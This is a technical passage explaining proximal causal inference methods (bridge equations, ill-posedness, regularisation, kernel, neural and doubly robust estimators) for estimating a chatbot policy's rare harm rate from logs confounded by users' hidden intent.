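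Shen, Kallus and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Analysis Without Structural Equations*, argue that exact solutions may well not exist in practice, and that estimators built on the assumption that they do may "deteriorate very ungracefully". They instead choose the $h$ that minimises the average squared gap between $Th$ and $r$, which gives the usual answer when an exact solution exists. With a finite number of proxy values, a best-fitting function always exists, but with continuous proxies even that requires an assumption. The best fit also doesn't necessarily give the true harm rate. In the locksmith example, it gives 2.3 per 10,000, while the true rate is 6.0.

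The equations can also have many solutions. Suppose a fair coin splits the users with $W=1$ into two groups, so that $W$ has three values and $Z$ still has two. Scores of 0.075 for both groups solve the equations, but so do scores of 0.150 and 0, because the equations depend only on the average of the two scores. Every solution gives a harm rate of 6.0, since the coin is unrelated to who got full answers. If the old policy had treated the two groups differently and $Z$ couldn't distinguish them, the solutions would give different harm rates.

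This is common when $Z$ has few values. van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Inference with Many Weak Instruments*, point out that an instrument with a finite number of values gives only that many equations, too few to determine a function of a continuous variable. A developer who used a yes-or-no flag as $Z$ and a continuous risk score as $W$ would have the same problem. A common remedy is to choose the solution with the smallest average square, which in the coin example gives both groups 0.075.

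### Singular values

The opening example has exactly one solution, but that solution is very sensitive to the data. To see why, split functions of $W$ into patterns $\phi_1,\phi_2,\dots$ and functions of $Z$ into patterns $\psi_1,\psi_2,\dots$, chosen so that

$$T\phi_i=\sigma_i\psi_i$$

Averaging turns each pattern $\phi_i$ in $W$ into a pattern $\psi_i$ in $Z$, multiplied by the singular value $\sigma_i$, which here is never more than 1. Each pattern has an average square of 1, and the average product of two different patterns in the same variable is zero. If the bridge contains an amount $h_i$ of $\phi_i$, the harm rates contain an amount $r_i=\sigma_ih_i$ of $\psi_i$. The analyst recovers the bridge by computing $h_i=r_i/\sigma_i$ for each pattern.

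Suppose three components have singular values of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the analyst measures each $r_i$ with an error of 0.001. The errors in the corresponding components of the bridge are then 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The last error is a hundred times larger than the first, even though the measurement errors are equal.

In the running example, the singular values are 1 and 0.0088. The component with singular value 1 is constant across users. The other is the difference between users with $W=1$ and those with $W=0$, and its singular value equals the correlation between $W$ and $Z$ among full answers. To recover this second component, the analyst has to divide by 0.0088, which multiplies errors in it by 113.

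This two-by-two problem is well-posed by Hadamard's definition, because dividing by 0.0088 is a continuous operation, but numerical analysts would call it badly conditioned. With continuous proxies, $T$ usually has infinitely many singular values that approach zero. As Ghassami and colleagues explain, an error of $\delta$ in component $i$ of the data becomes $\delta/\sigma_i$ in the solution, so an arbitrarily small error can have an arbitrarily large effect if it falls on a late enough component. Small singular values also make it harder for a solution to exist, because by Picard's theorem $\sum_i r_i^2/\sigma_i^2$ must be finite, so the components of $r$ have to shrink faster than the singular values.

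### What a ridge penalty does to the weakest component

The usual response is regularisation, which accepts some bias in return for a more stable answer. Ridge regularisation, also called Tikhonov regularisation, chooses the $h$ that minimises

$$\|Th-r\|^2+\lambda\|h\|^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the average square and $\lambda$ is the penalty for large scores. Each component of the solution becomes

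$$\hat h_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_i^2+\lambda}\,r_i$$

so the analyst keeps a fraction $\sigma_i^2/(\sigma_i^2+\lambda)$ of the true component. With a penalty of 0.0001, the three-component example gives:

| Singular value | Signal kept | Error from the data, no penalty | Error from the data, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.010 | 0.0099 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 0.100 | 0.050 |

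The penalty hardly affects the two stronger components, but it halves both the signal and the error in the weakest. This helps if the signal is small. If the true component is 0.02, the analyst loses 0.01 of it but removes 0.05 of error, so the estimate improves. If the true component is 0.2, the loss is 0.1, and the combined error (the square root of the summed squares) is 0.11, slightly worse than the 0.1 with no penalty. Because the analyst doesn't know the true size, they don't know the best penalty either.

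*Nonparametric methods for inference in the presence of instrumental variables* (Hall and Horowitz, 2005) measured this tradeoff in simulations with 200 observations each. At one setting of the other tuning parameter, raising the penalty from 0.05 to 0.20 halved the variance from 0.0162 to 0.0081 but increased the squared bias from 0.0065 to 0.0268. Of the four penalties tested, 0.10 gave the lowest total error.

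In the running example, regularisation makes the candidate look safer than it is, because the second component accounts for the whole correction for hidden intent. A ridge penalty moves the estimate back towards the unadjusted harm rate of 2.1 per 10,000. Even with exact expected counts, a penalty of 0.0001 lowers the estimate from 6.0 to 3.8, and a penalty of 0.001 lowers it to 2.4. Another common method, spectral cutoff, discards every component whose singular value is below a threshold. A threshold of 0.01 would remove the correction completely and return the unadjusted rate.

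### Mild and severe cases

With continuous proxies, the faster the singular values fall, the more errors in the data grow when we solve for the bridge. An equation is mildly ill-posed if its singular values fall as a power of their index $i$, such as $1/i$, and severely ill-posed if they fall exponentially, such as $1/2^i$. The tenth singular value would be 0.1 in the first example and about 0.001 in the second.

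Ordinary data can produce severe ill-posedness. In *Efficiency Bounds for Estimating Linear Functionals of Nonparametric Regression Models*, Severini and Tripathi (2007) show that for two jointly normal variables with correlation $\rho$, the singular values are the powers of $\rho$. If two risk scores were jointly normal among full answers with a correlation of 0.5, their singular values would be 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on.

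The known limits on accuracy come from research on instrumental variables, where an unknown curve takes the place of the bridge and the instrument takes the place of $Z$. Chen and Reiß (2007), in *On rate optimality for ill-posed inverse problems in econometrics*, derive the fastest rate at which any method can reduce the average squared error of the curve in the worst case:

$$\text{mild: } n^{-2s/(2s+2b+d)}\qquad\qquad \text{severe: } (\log n)^{-2s/b}$$

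$s$ measures how smooth the curve is, $b$ measures how fast the singular values fall, and $d$ is the number of dimensions of the curve's input. Ordinary regression has no averaging to undo, so its rate is the formula for the mild case with $b=0$. The table shows how much data it would take to halve the typical error, starting from a million records, when $s=2$, $d=1$, and $b=1$ for the two ill-posed cases. The comparison leaves out the constants in the rates.

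| Problem | Squared error shrinks like | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | $n^{-4/5}$ | 6 times as much |
| Mildly ill-posed | $n^{-4/7}$ | 11 times as much |
| Severely ill-posed | $(\log n)^{-4}$ | about 300 times as much |

Halving the error again in the severe case would take another 3,300 times as much data, or a trillion records in all.

A better estimator can't beat these rates. *Nonparametric instrumental variable estimation under monotonicity* (2015) describes the slow logarithmic rate as an intrinsic feature of the problem. Chen and Reiß prove that the same lower bound applies even when the analyst knows $T$ exactly, so the slow rate doesn't come from having to estimate $T$.

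### The source condition

Small singular values do less damage if the bridge barely depends on the components they affect. The source condition is an assumption of this kind. In words, the bridge must consist mainly of patterns that survive the averaging well. In symbols, for some $\beta>0$ there is a function $w_0$ with a finite average square such that

$$h=(T^*T)^{\beta/2}w_0,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \sum_i\frac{h_i^2}{\sigma_i^{2\beta}}<\infty$$

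for the solution with the smallest average square. $T^*$ is the reverse operator, which averages a function of $Z$ for each value of $W$. A larger $\beta$ is a stronger assumption and makes the problem easier.

In the three-component example with $\beta=1$, a bridge with components 1, 0.1 and 0.01 gives a sum of 3. Reversing their order gives a sum of about 10,000. A sum over finitely many components is always finite, so in a small table the size of the sum matters rather than whether it is finite.

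The running example resembles the reversed order. The constant component of the bridge is 0.0002, and the component with singular value 0.0088 is 0.025, about 120 times as large. This is because almost all the danger comes from a small group of users, whom $Z$ and $W$ can barely distinguish among full answers. Other rare harms that depend on hidden intent probably have the same structure, so a developer shouldn't assume the bridge is smooth just because that is standard elsewhere.

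### Why an average can be easier than the bridge

The developer needs only the bridge's average over all traffic. In the opening example, nine extra harms raised $h(1)$ by 102 per 10,000 and lowered $h(0)$ by 11. Since far more users have $W=0$, these changes nearly cancelled in the average, and the estimated harm rate rose only from 6.0 to 6.6 per 10,000.

To see when this happens, write the harm rate as a weighted average over full answers:

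$$V=\mathbb{E}[\alpha(W)\,h(W)\mid A=1],\qquad \alpha(w)=\frac{P(W=w)}{P(W=w\mid A=1)}$$

The weights are 1.046 for $W=1$ and 0.995 for $W=0$. If $\gamma_i$ is the amount of pattern $\phi_i$ in $\alpha$, then

$$V=\sum_i\gamma_ih_i=\sum_i\frac{\gamma_i}{\sigma_i}\,r_i$$

An error in $r_i$ is now multiplied by $\gamma_i/\sigma_i$ instead of $1/\sigma_i$. For the weak component in the running example, $\gamma_i$ is 0.0154, so the factor is 1.7 instead of 113.

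With infinitely many components, $\gamma_i$ has to fall fast enough to make up for the falling singular values. Severini and Tripathi prove that the error in an average can shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, the usual rate for a sample average, only if there is a function $\tilde q$ with a finite average square such that

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde q(Z)\mid W,A=1]=\alpha(W),\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad\sum_i\frac{\gamma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}<\infty$$

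Since $\alpha(W)$ equals $P(A=1)/P(A=1\mid W)$, this is the equation for the treatment bridge $q$ multiplied by a constant. So the condition requires a treatment bridge with finite variance. In the running example the sum is 4, so the weighted full answers are about as informative as a quarter as many equally weighted ones.

An average can fail this test even when the data determine it uniquely. In Severini and Tripathi's normal example, the average of the unknown function times any polynomial passes. An average that counts only people below some cutoff fails, because averaging over a normal distribution produces smooth functions, which can't reproduce a sudden jump. The natural estimator then has infinite variance, even if the analyst knows $\rho$. A developer might want to evaluate a candidate that refuses everyone whose score on $W$ exceeds a threshold. If the two proxies were jointly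 normal among full answers, this candidate's harm rate would fail the test, although the harm rate of a candidate that fully answers everyone might pass.

The same condition matters when $Z$ isn't quite valid. According to *Nonparametric Instrumental Variables Estimation Under Misspecification* (2019), robust estimation of an average is possible under this condition and generally impossible without it. Suppose having $Z=1$ directly raises the harm rate of full answers by 1 per 10,000 among users with the same intent. The log then looks the same as it did with the nine extra harms, so the estimate rises from 6.0 to 6.6 per 10,000. But only about a tenth of users have $Z=1$, so the candidate's true rate rises only to 6.1, and the estimate is about 0.5 too high.

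### Strongly identified averages

A treatment bridge with finite variance is necessary for the usual rate, but it isn't always sufficient. The analyst also has to estimate both bridges, and errors in them may shrink too slowly. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Inference on Strongly Identified Functionals of Weakly Identified Functions*, therefore propose a stricter condition. They call an average strongly identified if some function $\xi(W)$ with a finite average square satisfies

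$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[\xi(W)\mid Z,A=1]\,\big|\,W,A=1\big]=\alpha(W),\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad\sum_i\frac{\gamma_i^2}{\sigma_i^4}<\infty$$

The inner average is then a treatment bridge, up to the same constant as before. The table compares the conditions for $\sigma_i=1/2^i$, a severely ill-posed case.

| $\gamma_i$ | Data determine the average | Treatment bridge with finite variance | Strongly identified |
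|---|---|---|---|
| $1/2^i$ | yes | no | no |
| $1/3^i$ | yes | yes | no |
| $1/5^i$ | yes | yes | yes |

The benefit of the stricter condition is that the bias from using estimates $\hat h$ and $\hat\xi$ in the doubly robust formula is at most

$$\|T(\hat h-h)\|\times\|T(\hat\xi-\xi)\|$$

Both errors are measured after averaging. In the three-component example, the bridge errors were 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, but averaging shrinks them all back to 0.001. An estimated bridge can therefore be far from the truth and still be good enough if it fits the bridge equation well. Bennett and colleagues prove that the final estimate can then converge at the usual rate, as long as the models used to estimate the functions aren't too complex. This holds however ill-posed the equation for $h$ is, even if it has many solutions, which is what they mean by "weakly identified". In practice, the analyst must also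 estimate the inner average, which adds some error, but the result still holds.

Shen and colleagues need a version of the same condition when the equation for $h$ has no exact solution. One can instead assume that one of the two bridges satisfies a source condition. Bennett and colleagues, who study that condition, give a single procedure that achieves the usual convergence rate if either bridge equation is sufficiently well-posed, without the analyst having to know which. That could help with rare harms, since the treatment bridge depends on how the old policy responded and not on how often harm occurs.

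There is some reason to expect $\alpha$ to be well-behaved for a chatbot. If $W$ is valid, the old policy's rate of full answers varies with $W$ only because intent varies with $W$. The weight $\alpha(W)$ is then an average over intents, and it changes abruptly with $W$ only if the distribution of intent does. A treatment bridge with finite variance is plausible if $Z$ reflects the same differences in intent and the old policy sometimes answered users of every kind.

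But these theorems concern what happens as the log grows without limit. In the running example, strong identification holds automatically because there are only two components, yet the sum in the condition is about 39,000, compared with 4 for the treatment bridge. With constants this large, the theorem guarantees little about a log of any particular size.

The small factor of 1.7 also applies only to errors in $r$, the harm rates, but the analyst has to estimate $T$ too. In the running example, 10.9% of fully answered users with $Z=1$ have $W=1$. If the analyst put this share half a percentage point too high and had everything else right, the estimated harm rate would be 4.3 per 10,000. If they put it half a point too low, the estimate would be 12.0. The errors are lopsided because the analyst divides by the difference between the two rows, which is only 0.88 points. The shared false alarms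 between proxies distorted the estimate so much earlier because they also changed $T$.

### Weak proxies, ill-posedness and poor overlap

Each proxy, when weak, comes close to violating a different premise. For $Z$, that premise is completeness, which requires $Z$ to vary enough with intent. Suppose the share of users with $Z = 1$ falls from 70% to 20% among those with harmful intent and stays at 10% among the others. Completeness still holds, but the sum for the treatment bridge rises from 4 to 110.

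A weak $W$ makes it less plausible that an outcome bridge exists. If $W$ were the proxy with 20% and 10%, the two scores would have to differ by 0.50 instead of 0.083 to produce the same difference in harm. Errors in $T$ would then matter more, because they are multiplied by the difference between the scores. If $W$ were unrelated to intent, no bridge would exist. For the treatment bridge, the roles of $Z$ and $W$ are reversed.

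Analysts can easily confuse weak proxies with ill-posedness and poor overlap, since all three make estimates unstable. But each can occur without the others:

- Weak proxies alone: $Z$ and $W$ are binary and each equals 1 for 15% of users with harmful intent and 10% of the others. The old policy fully answered 80% of the first group and 90% of the second. Overlap is good, and the equation has one solution that changes continuously with the data. But the smaller singular value is only 0.00024. The log would have to be enormous, though once it was large enough, four times as much data would halve the error as usual.
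- Ill-posedness alone: $Z$ and $W$ are jointly normal risk scores with a correlation of 0.9 among full answers, and the old policy fully answered at least half of the users at every level of intent. These are strong proxies, and the first few components of the bridge are easy to estimate. But the singular values are powers of 0.9, which fall below 0.01 by the 44th power and keep falling. Fine details of the bridge are therefore almost impossible to recover, although its average may not depend on them.
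- Poor overlap alone: the log records intent itself, so both proxies are perfect and both singular values are 1. But the old policy fully answered only one in 1,000 users with harmful intent. In a million conversations, that is ten full answers, and there is a 60% chance that none of them led to harm. The estimate would then be about 1 per 10,000. A single harm would carry a weight of 1,000 and raise the estimate to about 11. The estimate would be right on average but could never come close to the true rate of 6.

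These problems also need different remedies. Weak proxies require better signs of intent, while ill-posedness requires regularisation or a target that doesn't depend on fine details. None of these would help with poor overlap, where the developer needs more examples of full answers to the users whom the old policy usually refused.

Adding more values to $Z$ doesn't reliably fix weak proxies. Van der Laan and colleagues study instruments with very many values, such as membership in many past experiments, where each value has few observations. Together, the values may carry enough information, but standard estimators can stay biased however many values there are. A developer who used hundreds of sign-up sources as $Z$, each with a handful of users, could have the same problem.

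In real logs, the three problems often occur together, partly because a cautious old policy weakens the proxies. Among all users in the running example, the correlation between $Z$ and $W$ is 0.038. Among those who got full answers, it is 0.0088, less than a quarter as large, because the old policy refused most of the users who produce the correlation.

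## Estimators that solve the bridge equation

An analyst can solve the bridge equation by hand in the running example, but real logs have many contexts, and proxies may have many values. The analyst then has to choose a family of functions for the bridge, a measure of how badly a function violates the equation, and usually a penalty that keeps the solution stable.

### Two-stage least squares

The simplest bridge is a straight line, which an analyst can fit with the two-stage least squares introduced earlier. *Regression-Based Proximal Causal Inference* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this with ordinary regression software. The analyst regresses $W$ on the response type $A$ and on $Z$, then regresses harm on $A$ and the predicted value $\hat W$. Both regressions include any recorded context. To estimate the harm rate if everyone got a full answer, the analyst sets $A=1$ in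 the second regression and replaces $\hat W$ with the average of $W$ over all traffic.

The procedure has no penalty to tune, but it assumes that the hidden cause changes the outcome by the same amount under either treatment. This is false in the running example, where intent makes no difference after a refusal. The correct slope on $W$ is 0.083 for full answers and zero for refusals, but the regression fits a single slope of 0.018 to both. Even with exact expected counts, it estimates 2.9 harms per 10,000 if everyone gets a full answer (the true rate is 6.0) and −6.9 if everyone gets a refusal (the true rate is 0). Fitting each response type separately solves this problem.

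Weak proxies make the estimate worse because the predictions from the first regression barely vary. Among full answers in the running example, $Z$ explains only 0.008% of the variance in $W$. The prediction $\hat W$ is 10.0% for some users and 10.9% for the rest, and the last regression estimates a slope from that small difference.

### Basis functions and kernels

If the bridge may be curved, the analyst can write it as a weighted sum of fixed functions of $W$, such as powers or splines. Let $\psi(W)$ and $\phi(Z)$ be lists of such functions, and let $h(w)=u^\top\psi(w)$. Xu, Kanagawa and Gretton (2021), in *Deep Proxy Causal Learning and its Application to Confounded Bandit Policy Evaluation*, describe the two regressions that earlier researchers used. For full answers in one context, they are

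$$\hat M=\arg\min_M\frac1n\sum_i\big\|\psi(W_i)-M\phi(Z_i)\big\|^2+\lambda_1\|M\|^2$$

$$\hat u=\arg\min_u\frac1n\sum_i\big(Y_i-u^\top\hat M\phi(Z_i)\big)^2+\lambda_2\|u\|^2$$

This is two-stage least squares with more columns and two ridge penalties. The analyst can choose the penalties by checking each regression's prediction error on held-out data. If the proxies are weak, the predicted features $\hat M\phi(Z)$ hardly vary, so very different values of $u$ fit about equally well. The penalty $\lambda_2$ then largely determines the result, and it shrinks the coefficients, so they correct too little for intent.

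Kernel methods replace the list of functions with a measure of how similar two records are, which amounts to using infinitely many basis functions. Mastouri, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Proximal Causal Learning with Kernels*, developed two such methods. Kernel proxy variable (KPV) is the kernel version of the two ridge regressions above. Proxy maximum moment restriction (PMMR) needs only one step:

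$$\hat h=\arg\min_h\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(Y_i-h(W_i)\big)\big(Y_j-h(W_j)\big)\,k(Z_i,Z_j)+\lambda\|h\|^2$$

Here $k(Z_i,Z_j)$ is large when two users have similar values of $Z$. If similar users tend to have errors of the same sign, the sum is large, which shows that the errors still depend on $Z$. A weak $Z$ makes this dependence hard to detect even when $h$ is badly wrong.

These methods are easy to get wrong. Mastouri and colleagues point out that the first version of a related kernel method, from Singh's *Kernel Methods for Unobserved Confounding* (2020), wasn't guaranteed to approach the right answer with more data. They also thank Singh for finding an error in their own convergence rates.

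In a simulation with a curved effect, KPV's average error barely fell, from 0.499 with 200 records to 0.491 with 1,000. PMMR's fell more, from 0.533 to 0.472. Kernel regression that treated both proxies as ordinary covariates had an error of 0.607 with 1,000 records, and linear two-stage regression had an error of 1.10.

Both methods also use a table of similarities between every pair of records. For a million conversations, that table would have a trillion entries, so a developer would need an approximation.

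### Min-max estimation

Min-max, or adversarial, estimation looks for any remaining pattern in the errors by means of a second function $f$, called the critic:

$$\min_h\max_f\;\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\big(Y_i-h(W_i)\big)f(Z_i)-f(Z_i)^2\Big]-\lambda_f\|f\|^2+\lambda_h\|h\|^2$$

For each candidate bridge $h$, the algorithm picks the critic that best matches the errors $Z$ can predict. With unlimited data and no penalties, the best critic is half the gap between the two sides of the bridge equation, and the objective's maximum is a quarter of the average squared gap. Minimising this maximum over $h$ therefore closes the gap without a separate regression for $W$. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) estimates six bridges this way, three of each kind, to separate the routes by which a treatment affects an outcome.

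The analyst has to tune both penalties and decide how flexible each function should be. When $Z$ is weak, a bad bridge leaves only a faint pattern for the critic to match, and a strong penalty on $f$ can keep the critic from matching it.

### Neural features and the confounded bandit

Xu and colleagues replaced the fixed functions $\psi$ and $\phi$ with neural networks. Their method, deep feature proxy variable (DFPV), alternates between the two regressions and adjusts the networks after each. It can learn useful features from images or other complex data, but these features can't add information about intent that the proxies lack. The analyst must also choose the networks' size and training schedule. The algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the best fit, because its updates leave out part of how one regression depends on the other.

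The team also applied proxies to a contextual bandit with a hidden confounder. Evaluating a policy requires only a small change to the last step. Instead of averaging the bridge for one response type, the analyst averages it over the candidate's response probabilities:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a\pi(a\mid X_i)\,\hat h(W_i,a,X_i)$$

The bridge doesn't depend on the candidate, so a company can fit it once and use it to compare many candidates. Xu and colleagues require that the information a policy uses be unrelated to $W$ once the hidden cause is known.

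Their experiment simulated an airline whose ticket prices and sales both depended on hidden demand. Fuel prices served as $Z$ and booking-page views as $W$. They used the logs to evaluate two new rules, one that set ticket prices from fuel prices and one that cut every ticket price by 30%. They divided the data equally between the two regressions and the final average, and ran 20 simulations for each setting. DFPV was more accurate than KPV and PMMR for both rules. This showed that proxies could be used to evaluate a policy from confounded logs, but the outcome was sales, which were plentiful and continuous.

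### Doubly robust estimation with sample splitting

The doubly robust formula given earlier corrects the outcome bridge's estimate with errors weighted by the treatment bridge. Analysts usually fit the bridges and evaluate the formula on different data. For a candidate policy $\pi$, the algorithm is:

1. Randomly split the conversations into two halves.
2. Fit $\hat h$ and $\hat q$ on one half, including all tuning.
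3. Put $\hat h$ and $\hat q$ into the formula for $V(\pi)$ and average it over the conversations in the other half.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.
5. Average the two estimates.

Without the split, a flexible $\hat h$ could fit individual harms in the same data that the analyst uses to correct it. Its errors would then look too small, which would make the correction too small. When harms are rare, splitting leaves few of them for each fit; each half of the running example's log contains only about 95. Using more than two parts leaves more data for each fit.

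The bias of this estimator is the product of the two bridges' errors. To see this for a candidate that fully answers everyone, treat $\hat h$ and $\hat q$ as fixed, which the split allows. By the equation for $h$, replacing $Y$ with $h(W)$ in the correction doesn't change its average. By the equation for $q$, the average of any function $g(W)$ over all traffic equals the average of $A\,q(Z)\,g(W)$. Therefore

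$$\begin{aligned}
\text{bias}&=\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\hat q(Z)\{h(W)-\hat h(W)\}\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\hat h(W)-h(W)\big]\\
&=-\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\{\hat q(Z)-q(Z)\}\{\hat h(W)-h(W)\}\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The bias is zero if either error is zero. Suppose penalties leave both bridges in the running example halfway between the naive values and the correct ones. Either bridge alone would then give 4.1 harms per 10,000. The doubly robust estimate would be 5.0, because its bias is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12$ of the original −3.9, or about −1.0, which is half the bias either bridge alone would leave.

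A developer who tracks many harms needs a separate outcome bridge for each one, but can reuse the treatment bridge because its equation doesn't contain the outcome. *Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies* (2026) uses the same property to estimate the probability that an outcome falls below each of many thresholds. The proxies still have to be valid for every harm.

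### Doubly robust neural estimation in 2026

Bozkurt, Galashov and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning with Neural Mean Embeddings*, added a neural treatment bridge to the outcome bridge of Xu and colleagues and made training more stable by retaining information from earlier batches. They prove that the smaller of the two bridges' errors limits the bias, provided both errors stay bounded. As in the strongly identified case, the bound measures these errors after averaging.

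They tested the method on the simulated ticket data, this time estimating sales at every price. The table gives the average squared error.

| Records | Kernel doubly robust, better of two | Neural outcome bridge | Neural treatment bridge | Both neural bridges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 85.6 | 23.6 | 174.1 | 19.0 |
| 20,000 | 80.3 | 20.2 | 145.8 | 15.8 |

Adding the treatment bridge to the outcome bridge improved the estimates, although the treatment bridge was useless alone. Combining the two gave the lowest average error in six of eight settings, which were drawn from four benchmarks. A neural version of PMMR had the lowest average error in the other two.

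A separate test with 4,000 records weakened $W$ in steps. The error of the outcome bridge rose from 1.26 to 7.60, that of the treatment bridge from 1.59 to 2.94, and that of the combination from 0.76 to 5.06. The combination was the best choice with strong proxies. With weak ones it was better than the outcome bridge but worse than the treatment bridge, so double robustness gives only some protection against the worse bridge. Even with the exact formula for the outcome bridge, the error rose from 0.68 to 3.48, because a weak $W$ makes the correct bridge itself more extreme, which better fitting cannot change.

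### Decision-aware fitting

In *Decision-Aware Proximal Bridge Learning for Optimal Treatment Selection*, Garriga, Almodóvar and colleagues (2026) aim to choose the best dose for each person, so they care most about errors near that dose. Their algorithm fits a bridge, finds the dose that looks best, and refits with more weight on records near it, while keeping some weight on every other dose. Positive weights that depend only on the treatment and context don't change the correct bridge, but they affect which errors remain in a finite sample. Weights that depended on the harm label would change the bridge unless the analyst corrected for them.

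The researchers added the weights to KPV, PMMR, DFPV and neural PMMR, and ran ten simulations on each of two datasets, one using real gene-expression data from cancer patients. The weights generally reduced the loss from choosing the wrong dose, while the error over all doses stayed about the same. When they degraded the proxies, all the methods generally got worse, but the weighted versions kept their advantage in choosing doses. A safety team could similarly give more weight to the contexts where it expects most of the harm, but nobody seems to have tested this.

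### ProximalFM

Muller, Kharel and colleagues (2026), in *PROXIMALFM*, train a transformer on many simulated datasets that satisfy the proxy assumptions, instead of solving a bridge equation for each dataset. Given a new dataset, the network directly predicts how the treatment's effect varies with the recorded context. It needs no tuning on the new data, because the simulations set its prior over possible answers.

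The main benchmark combined real covariates from 12 datasets with simulated proxies, treatments and outcomes. Varying the strength of the confounding, the strength of the proxies and the shape of the relationships gave 288 test cases. Errors are scaled so that predicting the true average effect for everyone gives an error of 1. The table shows average errors with 512 records, strong confounding and curved relationships.

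| Method | Weak proxies | Strong proxies |
|---|---|---|
| ProximalFM | 1.15 | 0.79 |
| Best version of PMMR | 1.12 | 0.99 |
| Best version of KPV | 2.01 | 0.96 |
| Network that assumes no hidden confounding, averaged over the proxies | 1.25 | 0.78 |

None of the methods tested scored below 1 in this setting when the proxies were weak, and when they were strong, a network that treated them as ordinary covariates did as well as ProximalFM. ProximalFM had its clearest advantage with larger samples, strong confounding and weak proxies, but in the curved version of that setting it improved little beyond 2,048 records, the largest sample size in its training. Its uncertainty intervals were too narrow on data unlike its simulations. In 12 tests on a physical apparatus with known causes, methods that ignore hidden confounding beat all the proximal methods, including ProximalFM.

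### Fitting a rare yes-or-no outcome

None of the benchmarks above used a rare yes-or-no outcome, and ProximalFM's training data contained only continuous outcomes. At the running example's logged harm rate, the 20,000 records in the largest ticket dataset would contain about four harms, and the 2,048 records that ProximalFM can use well would contain 0.4 on average.

Most of these methods minimise squared error or something close to it, and when a harm is rare, nearly every record is a zero. The table compares several bridges for full answers in the running example, using the squared error from the second regression.

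| Bridge | Estimated harms per 10,000 | Squared error above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for everyone | 0 | 0.044% |
| Constant, no correction for intent | 2.1 | 0.023% |
| Half the correction | 4.1 | 0.006% |
| Correct | 6.0 | 0 |
| Twice the correction | 9.9 | 0.023% |

A constant bridge that predicts no harm fits almost as well as the correct one, so tuning by validation error can't reliably distinguish them. If an analyst holds out half of 100,000 conversations, the held-out half contains about four harms with $Z=1$ and about six with $Z=0$. Even if the analyst had the exact bridge, the constant one would have a lower validation error about 24% of the time. With a million conversations, this would happen less than 1% of the time, but the bridge with half the correction would still have a lower error than the exact one about 10% of the time.

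In practice, the analyst compares the constant with a noisy estimate of the bridge, which makes the constant look even better. Validation tends to select a strong penalty in such cases, which makes the candidate look safer than it is. Garriga and colleagues also found that decisions often improved without better predictions of the recorded outcomes, which is another reason not to rely on prediction error.

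The treatment bridge avoids part of this problem, because the analyst can tune it without any harm labels. Bozkurt and colleagues fit theirs without first estimating an inverse probability. For full answers, their approach amounts to minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,g(W)^2-2g(W)\big],\qquad g(W)=\mathbb{E}[q(Z)\mid W,A=1]$$

whose minimum is at $g(W)=1/P(A=1\mid W)$. In the running example, the pattern to fit is a refusal rate of 14.6% for users with $W=1$ and 10.2% for the others, which a large log shows clearly. But weak proxies still make it hard to recover $q$ from $g$, and the final estimate still averages over only 189 harms.

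Some fitted models also give negative harm rates. The average bridge score over all traffic can't correctly be negative, although individual scores can. The estimated average may be negative because the model is wrong, as in the pooled regression that gave −6.9, or because sampling noise makes some treatment weights negative. Setting a negative final estimate to zero hides the error without correcting its cause.

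Liu and colleagues offer regression methods designed for yes-or-no outcomes. When both $W$ and harm are binary, the steps are:

1. Fit a logistic regression of $W$ on $A$, $Z$ and $Y$.
2. For every conversation, use it to compute the log-odds that $W=1$ if $Y$ were 1.
3. Fit a logistic regression of $Y$ on $A$, $W$ and those log-odds.

The first regression includes the outcome because the odds ratio between $W$ and $Y$ is the same whichever is regressed on the other, so it must have the same value in both models. Liu and colleagues also give versions for other combinations of variable types, including Poisson regression for counts.

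The logistic method has been applied to data on 5,735 intensive-care patients, some of whom had a catheter placed in the heart. It estimated that the catheter lowered the log-odds of surviving 30 days by 0.40, compared with 0.36 from an ordinary logistic regression. Neither survival nor death was rare in this group, and the two estimates' 95% intervals overlapped almost entirely.

These regressions keep predicted probabilities between 0 and 1, but they don't suit the running example. The log contains no harms after refusals, so the estimated coefficient for a full answer would grow without limit. The method also assumes that the hidden cause has the same distribution in every group apart from a shift, which can't describe a harmful intent that 1% of users have and the rest lack. Even when the assumptions hold, the result is an odds ratio for users with the same intent and the same $W$, which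 the developer would still need to convert into a harm rate for all traffic.

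## Rare harms and weak proxies together

With exact expected counts, the bridges gave the true harm rate of 6.0 per 10,000. The counts in a real log vary at random, and weak proxies magnify the effect of that variation on the estimate. The amount of data the method needs therefore depends on the strength of the proxies as well as on the harm rate.

### The variance of the estimate

For a candidate that fully answers everyone, each conversation contributes

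$$\varphi=A\,q(Z)\{Y-h(W)\}+h(W)-V$$

to the error of the doubly robust estimate, where $V$ is the true harm rate and $h$ and $q$ are the bridges for full answers. Statisticians call $\varphi$ the influence function. In a large log, the error is approximately the average of $\varphi$, so its variance is $\sigma^2/n$ with $\sigma^2=\mathbb{E}[\varphi^2]$. For a comparison of two treatments, Cui and colleagues show that the mean square of the corresponding function is the efficiency bound when both bridges are unique, meaning that no well-behaved estimator can do better in their model. Choosing a different formula doesn't help either. With two binary proxies, one context and no penalties, the outcome bridge, the treatment bridge and the doubly robust formula all give exactly the same number when the analyst fits them to the same data.

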